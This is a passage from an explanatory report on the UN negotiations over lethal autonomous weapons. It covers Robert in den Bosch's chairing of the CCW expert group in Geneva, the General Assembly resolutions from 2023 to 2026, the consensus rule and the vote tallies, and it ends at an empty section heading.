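# Robert in den Bosch, the Geneva talks and the UN General Assembly on autonomous weapons

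## What are the Geneva and New York tracks, and what could in den Bosch decide?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have been discussing since 2014 whether such weapons need new international rules, and they now do so in both Geneva and New York. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired from 2024 to 2026. In New York, the UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on LAWS since 2023 and has held consultations open to every state.

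The Geneva and New York tracks differ in who takes part, but they differ more in their decision rules. One formal objection blocks a decision in Geneva, whereas a majority in New York can outvote even powerful objectors, though it can pass only recommendations.

### The Convention and its protocols

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, forbids in general terms weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. The CCW applies these prohibitions to one kind of weapon at a time. The main treaty contains general provisions, such as how states join and amend it, while five attached protocols contain the rules on specific weapons. These protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind people permanently, and explosive remnants of war.

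The CCW has 128 member states, formally called High Contracting Parties. They include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York, Robert in den Bosch said that who is a party is almost as important as the substance.

A state that joins the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) has to accept only two of its protocols, and it may choose which. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. A state can reject a protocol and remain in the CCW, so even if no party blocked a protocol on LAWS, each could still decline to join it.

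Any party can propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether they want a conference on it, and convenes one if a majority of at least eighteen agrees. Parties can also take up a proposal at a Review Conference, which is held every five years to review the treaty, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Either way, the conference has to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". That phrase is the basis of the consensus rule for protocols, because states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980.

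The consensus rule has a surprisingly thin basis in the texts. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), noted that the word "consensus" appears in neither the treaty's article on new protocols nor the rules of procedure. Some states opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 and let the treaty be adopted by consensus only because they had few objections to its text. Caughley accepted that a protocol needs consensus, but thought the parties could vote on lesser matters, such as which of two rival drafts to discuss first. In practice, the parties treat nearly everything as needing consensus.

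### What consensus means in practice

Consensus requires less than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two UNODA officials, defines it as the absence of a formal objection, where a request for a vote counts as an objection. A state can dislike much of a text, record its reservations and still join the consensus.

The same definition lets one state block a decision that all the others support. At the 2021 Review Conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons. Ebo and Prizeman describe a less visible effect, which is that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so an objector may look isolated when a wider group shares its view. They also credit the rule with making it easier for militarily significant states to take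 part, including some that doubt the need for new rules.

Objections extend even to procedural matters. In 2023 the parties could not confirm their own rules of procedure. In November 2024 they held their annual meeting informally after Russia objected over the role of observers, the states and organisations that may attend but have no part in decisions, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. For 2025 three regional groups at first could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat took the post on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and have no general debate, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. On 16 November 2026, the first day of the Seventh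 Review Conference, Russia blocked the agenda in another dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

### The road to the 2023 mandate

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on LAWS, and three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the CCW Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. (In den Bosch himself gave 2017 as the founding year in a 2024 briefing, and 2016, correctly, a year later.)

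Any party can send a delegation to the GGE, and despite the Group's name, the delegates speak for their governments rather than as independent specialists. In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles that the Group had drawn up. In 2021 the Group could not agree on how to write up its discussions.

For 2023, the Group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The parties rewrote this in November 2023, in discussions that civil society groups could not follow, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* notes. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023) directs the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The word "instrument" was new, and it gave the Group something specific to produce. Elements are the possible contents of an agreement, such as a description of the weapons and a list of prohibitions. The parties would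 have to take a further decision to turn them into a treaty.

The next phrase, "without prejudging its nature", leaves the legal form open. By 2020 states had proposed four options, according to Digital Watch: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. Positions had changed little by March 2026, when Russia and the United States, among others, still opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices (Al-Monitor, 2026). The phrase allowed these states to work alongside those that want a treaty. It also meant the Group could not decide whether the result would be legally binding. When the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding instrument, in den Bosch said in New York that this went "beyond our present mandate".

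The mandate requires the Group to act "by consensus" both in formulating the elements and in adopting the report. One party could therefore block a single paragraph, or accept every paragraph and still block the whole report. The mandate also includes "other possible measures", which gave the Group something else to offer if the elements failed, and requires the Group to take account of the existing protocols and of proposals from the parties.

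The Group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, but the parties wanted it to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". They gave it ten meeting days a year for three years. This was the first three-year mandate, and it meant the Group no longer had to negotiate a report every year, which had taken time from substantive discussion. The Group missed the preferred date and used both of its 2026 sessions.

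### The Chair's powers

In den Bosch is the Netherlands' ambassador-at-large for disarmament affairs and its permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva. He became chair of the GGE even though the parties had reserved the post for the Eastern European Group, one of the regional blocs that share such posts, and the Netherlands is not in that group.

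Robert in den Bosch had a fairly free hand in organising the work. His 2024 *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission* describes how he prepared his first session. He consulted the parties informally, drew up a timetable with three topics, sent delegations guiding questions on each and circulated a compilation of their answers. Afterwards he issued a summary under his own name and scheduled more consultations for May and June. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland served as "Friends of the Chair", sounding out other governments for him.

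The consultations mattered because ten days a year is very little time, but their format drew complaints. In November 2024 Human Rights Watch regretted that in den Bosch had held separate rounds for parties and for observers. He continued to hold a separate round for observers. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online meeting on 28 January 2026 at which he took them through his latest changes to the draft.

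In den Bosch probably had most influence through that draft, the "rolling text". He called it his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like, and he revised it between sessions in response to delegations' comments. It had five parts, which he called boxes: a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. He could also revise it quickly during a session, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new wording for the first box on both 3 and 4 September 2025. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". By August 2026 the elements filled paragraphs 25 to 46 of the Group's draft report, according to the ICRC's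 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

Because in den Bosch drafted the rolling text, delegations argued over his wording. In May 2025, for instance, he proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as the standard for human involvement, because most delegations thought the necessary level depended on the circumstances. But he could only propose wording, since the proviso at the head of the text put him in much the same position as an earlier CCW chair, whose draft on cluster munitions, Caughley wrote, had no status beyond that of a working paper.

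In den Bosch also could not change the mandate, add meeting days or settle the legal form. He opened the last session "by the powers conferred on me by the high contracting parties" (United Nations, 2026), and he read those powers narrowly. In March 2026 he told the Group that he would "adhere strictly to the mandate as agreed", according to a United Nations transcript. He did not plan to put recommendations in the report and wanted to leave the way forward to the Review Conference. A bolder chair might have tried to attach a proposal for treaty negotiations, but it would have needed consensus like everything else, and a fight over it could have prevented agreement on the elements.

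The Group adopted its report by consensus at the session that ended on 4 September 2026, and Robert in den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. In November that conference agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported.

What in den Bosch said as Chair is not automatically Dutch policy. He gave the New York briefing expressly "in my capacity as Chair", and a chair who needs Russia and Austria to accept the same paragraph has reason to keep his own government's preferences out of it. The Dutch position has to come from the government. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed to the September text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and the Netherlands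 welcomed it as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The Netherlands was not among the 44 states behind a 2025 working paper that declared them ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the rolling text. It may have been absent because its ambassador was Chair or because of its policy.

### How the General Assembly works

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. More than sixty of them have not joined the CCW, so they can vote in New York but can attend the Geneva talks only as observers.

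A resolution on weapons starts in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, to which every UN member belongs. States submit a draft there, negotiate over it and vote, and then the full Assembly votes again. Votes are routine in the committee, which according to Ebo and Prizeman adopted 63 drafts at its 2025 session, 49 of them by vote, and held another 160 votes on single paragraphs. A state that would block a text in Geneva can vote against it in New York, as can its allies, but the text still passes if the majority supports it.

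However, General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, which states may ignore, and a contested vote weakens them further. Diplomats like to reuse "agreed language", phrases that everyone has already accepted. Ebo and Prizeman note that diplomats are less likely to treat wording that passed by vote as agreed language.

The Assembly can nonetheless use a resolution to ask the Secretary-General for a report or convene meetings, and it has done both on LAWS. It can also open negotiations on a treaty, or adopt one that has stalled elsewhere. It did the latter with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional arms. States negotiated that treaty under a consensus rule, so objections from Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at the final conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154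 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 went the first way. The Assembly convened a conference by resolution, and the conference set rules that allowed voting and adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, objecting that the text was incompatible with its obligations to the alliance. But an Assembly vote cannot make a state join a treaty, and the nuclear-armed states, which stayed away from the negotiations, have not joined this one.

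## What has the General Assembly done about autonomous weapons since 2023?

Between 2023 and 2025 the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, all led by Austria, asked the Secretary-General for a report and held one two-day meeting. Large majorities supported every step, probably in part because the steps were small. The Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which it did for nuclear weapons in 2017.

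| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The two totals for each resolution differ mainly because some delegations miss one vote or the other. In 2024, for example, the yes vote rose by five between the committee and the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes the second time, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 yes votes a record that showed the urgency of treaty talks. But if abstentions count as votes, support was between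 90 and 93 percent in all six votes, so the record is weak evidence that opinion was shifting.

### The first resolution

In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. A year later Austria introduced the first draft resolution on the subject. A cross-regional group of states had developed it through consultations in Geneva and New York, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty. The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

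The Assembly first stressed that states urgently needed to address the problem, "in particular" through the GGE. In paragraph 2 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report the following year. In paragraph 3 it also invited views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. In the last paragraph it put LAWS on the agenda of its next session. Italian campaigners quoted by Atlas of Wars welcomed the text but acknowledged that it did not call for negotiations.

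Russia's delegate said it would vote against even this draft as a whole, and also against paragraphs 3 and 4, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Those paragraphs brought in outside organisations and ensured that the General Assembly would return to the subject, so Russia was objecting to the process as well as the content. China, Iran and Israel abstained.

The vote also included governments that have no say in Geneva. Egypt, which had signed the CCW but not ratified it, told the committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

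### What states told the Secretary-General

UNODA wrote to every government on 1 February 2024 and printed the replies that arrived by 25 May. The replies fill most of the 179 pages of the resulting report, A/79/88, published as the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Forty-two member states answered individually, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Other countries sent two joint replies, one of them a summit communiqué from 22 Latin American and Iberian countries. The State of Palestine and the European Union also replied, as did the Red Cross and 28 civil society groups or groupings. The Assembly had invited industry to contribute, but the annex has no industry section.

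UN officials condensed the governments' replies into a summary of about 13 pages. It attributes views to "many States" or "several States" without naming them, or uses the phrase "the view was expressed", which could mean a single government. Readers can therefore learn from it what states disagreed about, but not reliably how many were on each side.

States disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons. Some wanted a definition before going further, while others thought negotiations could start without one. Several objected to the word "lethal", arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that non-lethal force can also break the law. Several wanted to exclude air and missile defence systems, which have selected and engaged targets automatically for decades without legal controversy.

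Human control was another difficulty. Many states stressed that people must keep control over the use of force, and several said that nominal human input was not enough. Another view was that "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners favour, was not a useful focus, and that no single standard could fit every weapon and situation.

Many states supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons whose use would always violate international law and regulate the rest. This agreement was limited, since several states considered existing law sufficient, and a government can accept that unlawful weapons are prohibited without accepting any new rule. Several others wanted a treaty to fill gaps in the law. Some of these wanted it to ban systems designed to target people directly, which would go well beyond current obligations.

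In their replies, many states considered the GGE in Geneva the appropriate forum. Several feared that parallel processes would fragment the work, while several others saw advantages in a more inclusive forum, especially if it supported the Group. The idea that the Assembly might itself begin treaty negotiations appears only as a view that "was expressed". Many governments were nonetheless frustrated that the Group had achieved so little after years of talks, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* noted, but they seem mostly to have wanted the Geneva talks to move faster.

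### The Secretary-General's own recommendation

In the report's last section, Secretary-General António Guterres gave his own conclusions, which went further than the summary of states' views. He wrote that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them. He repeated his call, first made in July 2023, for states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

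Guterres did not say which forum should produce it. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and asked other states to attend as observers and consider joining the CCW. He also encouraged the Assembly to keep considering LAWS itself, because nearly every state belongs to it and it can connect these weapons with other questions of peace and security. He added that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters in the report, and they took up that suggestion within months.

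He had less success with his deadline. In November 2026 he was still urging the CCW's parties to move towards negotiating a binding instrument, as Deen reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

### Resolution 79/62 and "full complementarity"

The First Committee approved Austria's second draft on 5 November 2024, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December. The Assembly decided for the first time to hold its own meeting on LAWS, and it took some care in setting out how that meeting would relate to the Geneva talks.

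Under paragraph 7, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces on its page for the consultations, states were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the GGE's mandate and in a way that helped fulfil it. The stated purpose was to further the international community's understanding of the issues. States would thus discuss the report in New York, while work on the draft elements of an instrument stayed in Geneva.

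But the same paragraph also allows states to discuss the full range of views in the report, including proposals and aspects that the Group might not yet have discussed in detail. Governments worried about duplication and those that wanted to talk about human rights or policing could both cite the paragraph, which probably helped the resolution pass so easily. The paragraph did not specify how far the talks in New York could go and still complement the Group's work.

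Paragraph 9 scheduled the meeting for two days in New York in 2025 and opened it to the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross and civil society, including scientists and industry. In Geneva, by contrast, in den Bosch consulted observers separately from the parties.

Two days of talks was little compared with the Group's ten days a year. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* welcomed the first New York talks open to all states but complained that a few militarised states had narrowed the resolution's scope.

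### The consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross sent video messages, Sierra Leone's foreign minister spoke, and in den Bosch gave a briefing on the GGE's work. A UNODA official introduced the Secretary-General's report, and the participants then went through it by theme, starting with legal and humanitarian considerations, followed by security, technology and ethics, and finally the regional and global conferences that governments had held on autonomous weapons. Outside experts opened some of the sessions, including Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who briefed delegates on the law.

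At least 96 states, about half the UN's membership, took an active part in the informal consultations, along with many civil society groups, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). The organisers wanted a wider discussion than the one in Geneva and a chance for delegations that do not attend the GGE to learn and contribute. Reaching Critical Will judged that the meeting achieved both. It also reported that most participants strongly supported a legally binding instrument. However, Reaching Critical Will favours a treaty, and governments that oppose one had less reason to come, so this majority is not a reliable measure of opinion among all 193 members.

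The sessions on security and ethics show the wider scope most clearly. Robert in den Bosch's rolling text had no separate box for either topic. Under security, the Secretary-General's report had covered the risk of an arms race, the spread of LAWS to terrorists and criminals, and the possibility of states fitting them with nuclear weapons. Several states had also raised the use of LAWS by police forces. Police use falls largely outside the CCW, which deals with armed conflict, and brings in human rights law, which limits the use of force more strictly than IHL does.

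Human rights received more attention outside the formal meetings. At a lunchtime event organised by Austria and Stop Killer Robots, speakers from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Red Cross discussed technologies already in use, such as remote biometric surveillance, and what would happen if they were built into weapons.

The meeting could not produce any agreement, because the Assembly had asked it to consider a report and discuss views and had given it no draft to negotiate or decision to take. It could influence the instrument only through delegates who also followed the GGE, or through in den Bosch, who could take up a point in his next draft. The version of the rolling text that the Group discussed that September dates from 12 May, the day the consultations opened, so it is very unlikely to reflect them.

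In November 2025 Russia's delegate told the First Committee that the consultations had amounted to a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). He was warning against a separate proposal by the Netherlands and South Korea for three days of informal exchanges on military AI in general. His complaint was partly fair, since states had submitted their views in writing a year earlier and many had been making the same arguments in Geneva since 2014. But the consultations gave governments outside the CCW a rare chance to question experts and other states directly.

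### The 2025 resolution and the American vote

After the consultations, Stop Killer Robots asked unsuccessfully for another meeting in New York and a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

Austria and 20 other states submitted the third draft in October 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland among its sponsors, three of the four countries whose diplomats had served as in den Bosch's Friends of the Chair. Some of the governments behind the General Assembly process were therefore also helping to run the Geneva talks, and had little interest in damaging them. The Netherlands was not among the original sponsors.

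The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December. This time the Assembly convened no meeting and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, mainly called on the CCW's parties in Geneva to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

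Those last words went further than the GGE's mandate, which does not commit anyone to negotiate, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out when the parties agreed on it. The Assembly now named negotiations as the purpose of the work. Yet it did not say when they should begin, which forum should hold them or whether the result should be binding. It also did not mention the rolling text by name.

Some states had already gone further than the Assembly, which was still asking the parties to complete the elements. In September 2025, Brazil said in Geneva, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the Assembly's resolution did not reflect what it saw as a majority's wish to launch negotiations,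 and described the resolution as a modest attempt to support the Group without prejudging its outcome.

The most notable change was in the American vote. The United States had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, under President Biden. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that it voted against the 2025 resolution, under President Trump. The reference to future negotiations may have played a part, since the United States opposes new binding rules. But it also voted against two other resolutions about military AI that autumn, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One was the Dutch and South Korean text, whose first version the United States had supported a year earlier. A broader turn against UN work on military AI is therefore the likelier explanation.

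Israel, which had abstained in 2023, also voted against the resolution. Argentina, which had joined other states in proposing a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in 2022, abstained, as did China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. India, which had voted against in 2023, neither voted against nor abstained this time. The opponents were still few, but they now included both the United States and Russia, either of which can block a decision in Geneva.

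### The vote before the Review Conference

The First Committee returned to LAWS in October 2026, a few weeks before the CCW's Review Conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to use the committee's session to declare their intention to start negotiations urgently, and then to support a mandate for a new protocol at the Review Conference. The campaign was thus treating the committee mainly as a place to build pressure on the Geneva talks.

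In the committee, 163 states supported the new resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. In early September, Automated Decision Research had put the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's elements at just over 70, less than half as many. Voting yes in New York is easy for a government, and many governments that vote for a resolution on LAWS have not said that they would negotiate on a particular text.

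### Towards its own negotiations, or Geneva's?

From 2023 to 2025 the General Assembly's requests to the CCW's parties in Geneva became more pointed, and by 2025 it was pressing them to act rather than preparing to replace their talks. It had asked for views in 2023 and called a meeting in 2024, which could have been the first steps in a separate process. In 2025, however, it asked the parties to finish their draft and prepare for negotiations, and did not call a second meeting or set up a negotiating body.

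Austria and its partners had reasons not to call for negotiations in New York. The GGE's three-year mandate still had a year to run, and such a call would have given opponents in Geneva a reason to stop cooperating. It might also have lost the resolution some support, since many states had told the Secretary-General that they preferred the GGE. But in resolution 80/57 the Assembly again put LAWS on the agenda for its next session, so that states could propose something stronger in New York without first needing Russia's or America's consent.

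## How did in den Bosch describe Geneva's relation to New York?

As Chair, in den Bosch described the work in New York as helping the Geneva talks. He thought it could draw attention to autonomous weapons and cover subjects that the GGE left out, but that an effective agreement needed the military powers that belong to the CCW. In his public statements, he did not oppose the General Assembly's work or say where states should negotiate a treaty if the Geneva talks failed.

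In 2024 he mostly thanked other forums for their energy, but by March 2026 he was warning that some states might leave the Geneva talks for one of them.

### Energy from outside

In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, four months after the Assembly had adopted its first resolution on the subject. In den Bosch's *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference* credited Austria with a "key-role" in starting that resolution. He also called recent conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and the Netherlands "of immense value". He hoped that all these initiatives would "boost and stimulate" efforts in Geneva to agree on rules "within the GGE LAWS".

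That spring he also briefed the UN Disarmament Commission, a New York body in which all UN members discuss disarmament. He said he hoped the growing attention to LAWS, partly a result of events on the battlefield, would "energize our discussion". He did not mention the Assembly's resolution, although the Commission reports to the Assembly.

Little in the Group's text can readily be traced to New York. In September 2026, in den Bosch recalled drafting the first rolling text from states' proposals at the first session of 2024, the talks that followed and the Group's earlier work, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He thanked UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaigners and academics for their expertise, but did not mention the Assembly's resolutions or consultations. New York may still have had some influence, since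 many of the same governments spoke in both places.

Outside attention was probably more useful to him as pressure on the delegates. "I think the world is expecting it from us," he told them in March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). When he opened the last session on 31 August, he asked them to show the outside world that Geneva had "not lost the ability to negotiate", according to another United Nations transcript.

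### The subjects that Geneva left out

In den Bosch gave his fullest account on 12 May 2025, at the opening of the Assembly's consultations in New York. He told the diplomats there, many of whom were new to the subject, that meetings outside the GGE "broaden the scope of the international discussion" because they take up topics the Group does not discuss or does not discuss in detail. He said the Group had few meeting days and a "narrowly defined mandate", which he attributed to the parties' sense of urgency.

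The Group had ten days a year and needed to limit its agenda, but the mandate only partly explains what it left out. In den Bosch had reported in Vienna that participants in the Group's March 2024 session in Geneva raised ethical, security and geopolitical risks themselves. He later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that he had been "progressively focusing our discussions on areas that might command consensus", though he said he had not avoided harder ones. Some subjects probably received little space in the rolling text because the parties were unlikely to agree on them in time.

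This division of labour disadvantaged anyone who cared about those subjects. In den Bosch did not explain how a point about police use or nuclear risks made in New York would reach the Group's draft. He invited his audience to send the Group "insights, expertise, and ideas" to "bridge divergences", but that mainly helps with questions the Group is already discussing.

### "Everybody on board"

In den Bosch's main argument for Geneva was its membership. "The important actors in the field of LAWS are active participants in the GGE," he told the Vienna conference. In New York a year later, he contrasted the CCW's membership with that of some other weapons treaties, which he did not name. He was probably thinking of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

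In den Bosch concluded that it was better to take extra time for "a future-proof consensus with everybody on board" than to end up with "a relatively quick fix" that few militarily significant states supported. This is as close as he came to arguing against a treaty made outside the CCW. The CCW could hardly produce such a text under its consensus rule, so the quick fix would presumably have to come from another forum. But he did not name one, and he did not say that states should never try one.

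The argument has some force, because limits on a weapon achieve more when the states that build it accept them. However, a state can take part in talks for years without wanting them to produce a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said in a September 2026 speech that the CCW was the best platform for discussing LAWS and that he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions.

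Keeping every delegation's support also weakened the text. On 3 September 2026, the day before the Group adopted its report, in den Bosch removed a disputed paragraph partly about manufacturing. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph might return in "future negotiations on a possible instrument", according to the United Nations transcript. He told delegates that the report could not combine everything all 128 parties wanted and had to contain what they "collectively can agree to". Austria and Switzerland called the revised text a minimum basis for going further.

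### The invitation to observers

In den Bosch said in New York that states outside the CCW were "most welcome" to attend as observers, "or even better" to join. He repeated the invitation on 23 October 2025 at an event that the Netherlands held alongside the First Committee, two weeks before the committee voted on Austria's third draft. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), he encouraged all states, whether or not they were parties, to help shape the rules on LAWS, and invited them to the Group's two sessions in 2026.

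Observers can speak, submit papers, propose wording and publicly back a position. Three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) were among the 42 countries behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

But observers cannot stop the parties from deleting a paragraph, and they had less of the Chair's time. In January 2026 in den Bosch held two rounds of online consultations with the parties and one with observers, and he did the same in June. He held three more rounds in August, just before the final session, but did not mention a separate one for observers when he listed them for the Group. The January round for observers was open to states outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups, as Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Governments that had not joined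 the treaty were therefore consulted alongside campaigners, while the parties met separately. On the last evening in September, in den Bosch asked "the High Contracting Parties" to reconvene at 7.30 to finalise and adopt the report, according to the United Nations transcript.

Non-governmental observers had an even weaker position. In March 2026 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that observers would stay within their field of competence and not accuse states. Otherwise, its delegate said, the decision would be "null and void". In den Bosch took note and promised a technical debate that upheld "the rights of delegations", according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. He had told the New York consultations that observers played "a crucial role", but that role depended on Russia continuing to tolerate them.

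Observer status therefore addresses the complaint that states outside the CCW are not heard in Geneva, but they still have no part in its decisions. Joining would give them both, and in den Bosch consistently encouraged it. Several governments paid for nine delegates to attend in March 2026 and ten in August, and both times he told the delegates he hoped their states would consider joining. A new party can block a decision just as Russia or the United States can, but this is little help to a government whose complaint is that a few states can block everyone else.

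### A treaty "beyond our present mandate"

In den Bosch made his remark about the limits of the mandate soon after Guterres and the president of the ICRC addressed the same meeting, according to the order of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

He was right about the Group's powers, but the remark does not show whether he thought a treaty was desirable. The mandate also allowed the Group to write elements suitable for a treaty, and in New York he said the rolling text could be a basis for "a possible future instrument".

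In den Bosch kept to this line in 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that he expected states to miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument, which was in any case outside the Geneva talks' remit. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate told the Group that its work should not even serve as a step towards such an instrument. In den Bosch promised to put the statement on the record but did not comment on it.

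### Patience and the fear of being overtaken

In the same interview, which Reuters published on the second day of the March 2026 session, in den Bosch warned that states might be too late if they waited: "We will be overtaken by technological developments." This seems to conflict with what he told diplomats in New York ten months earlier, that it was worth taking extra time.

The two remarks are easier to reconcile in context. In May 2025 he was comparing a slow agreement in Geneva with a faster one without the military powers. In March 2026 he was urging the parties in Geneva to finish, with only two five-day sessions left. Even in New York he had said that the Group must achieve results "without delay". At the end of the March session he told delegates that "a window of opportunity is closing" and that he would personally see it as a failure if they could report only a good discussion.

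"Future-proof" also had a practical meaning in the drafting. The Group's working characterisation of LAWS is based on what a system can do. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that the Group had considered, but not adopted, proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. He later said the characterisation was meant to "withstand the test of time". Wording that stays useful as weapons change would partly justify the time spent on it.

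Still, even durable wording restrains no one until states accept it, and in the CCW a single party can delay that. If the technology is moving as fast as in den Bosch said, a treaty among fewer states may eventually be better than continued talks among all of them. He never said when that point might come. The question became harder to avoid in November, when the Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 after Russia had blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*).

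In the March interview he acknowledged, in Le Poidevin's paraphrase, a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the parties could not agree. This was a clear change from 2024, when he had described activity outside the Group only as a source of energy. Because we have only a paraphrase, it is unclear whether he thought such a treaty would be harmful or merely likely. "Elsewhere" could mean the General Assembly or a separate conference of willing states. Either way, the warning was useful to him as Chair because it reminded reluctant governments that blocking an agreement in Geneva could lead to a treaty they had no part in writing.

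### After the September agreement

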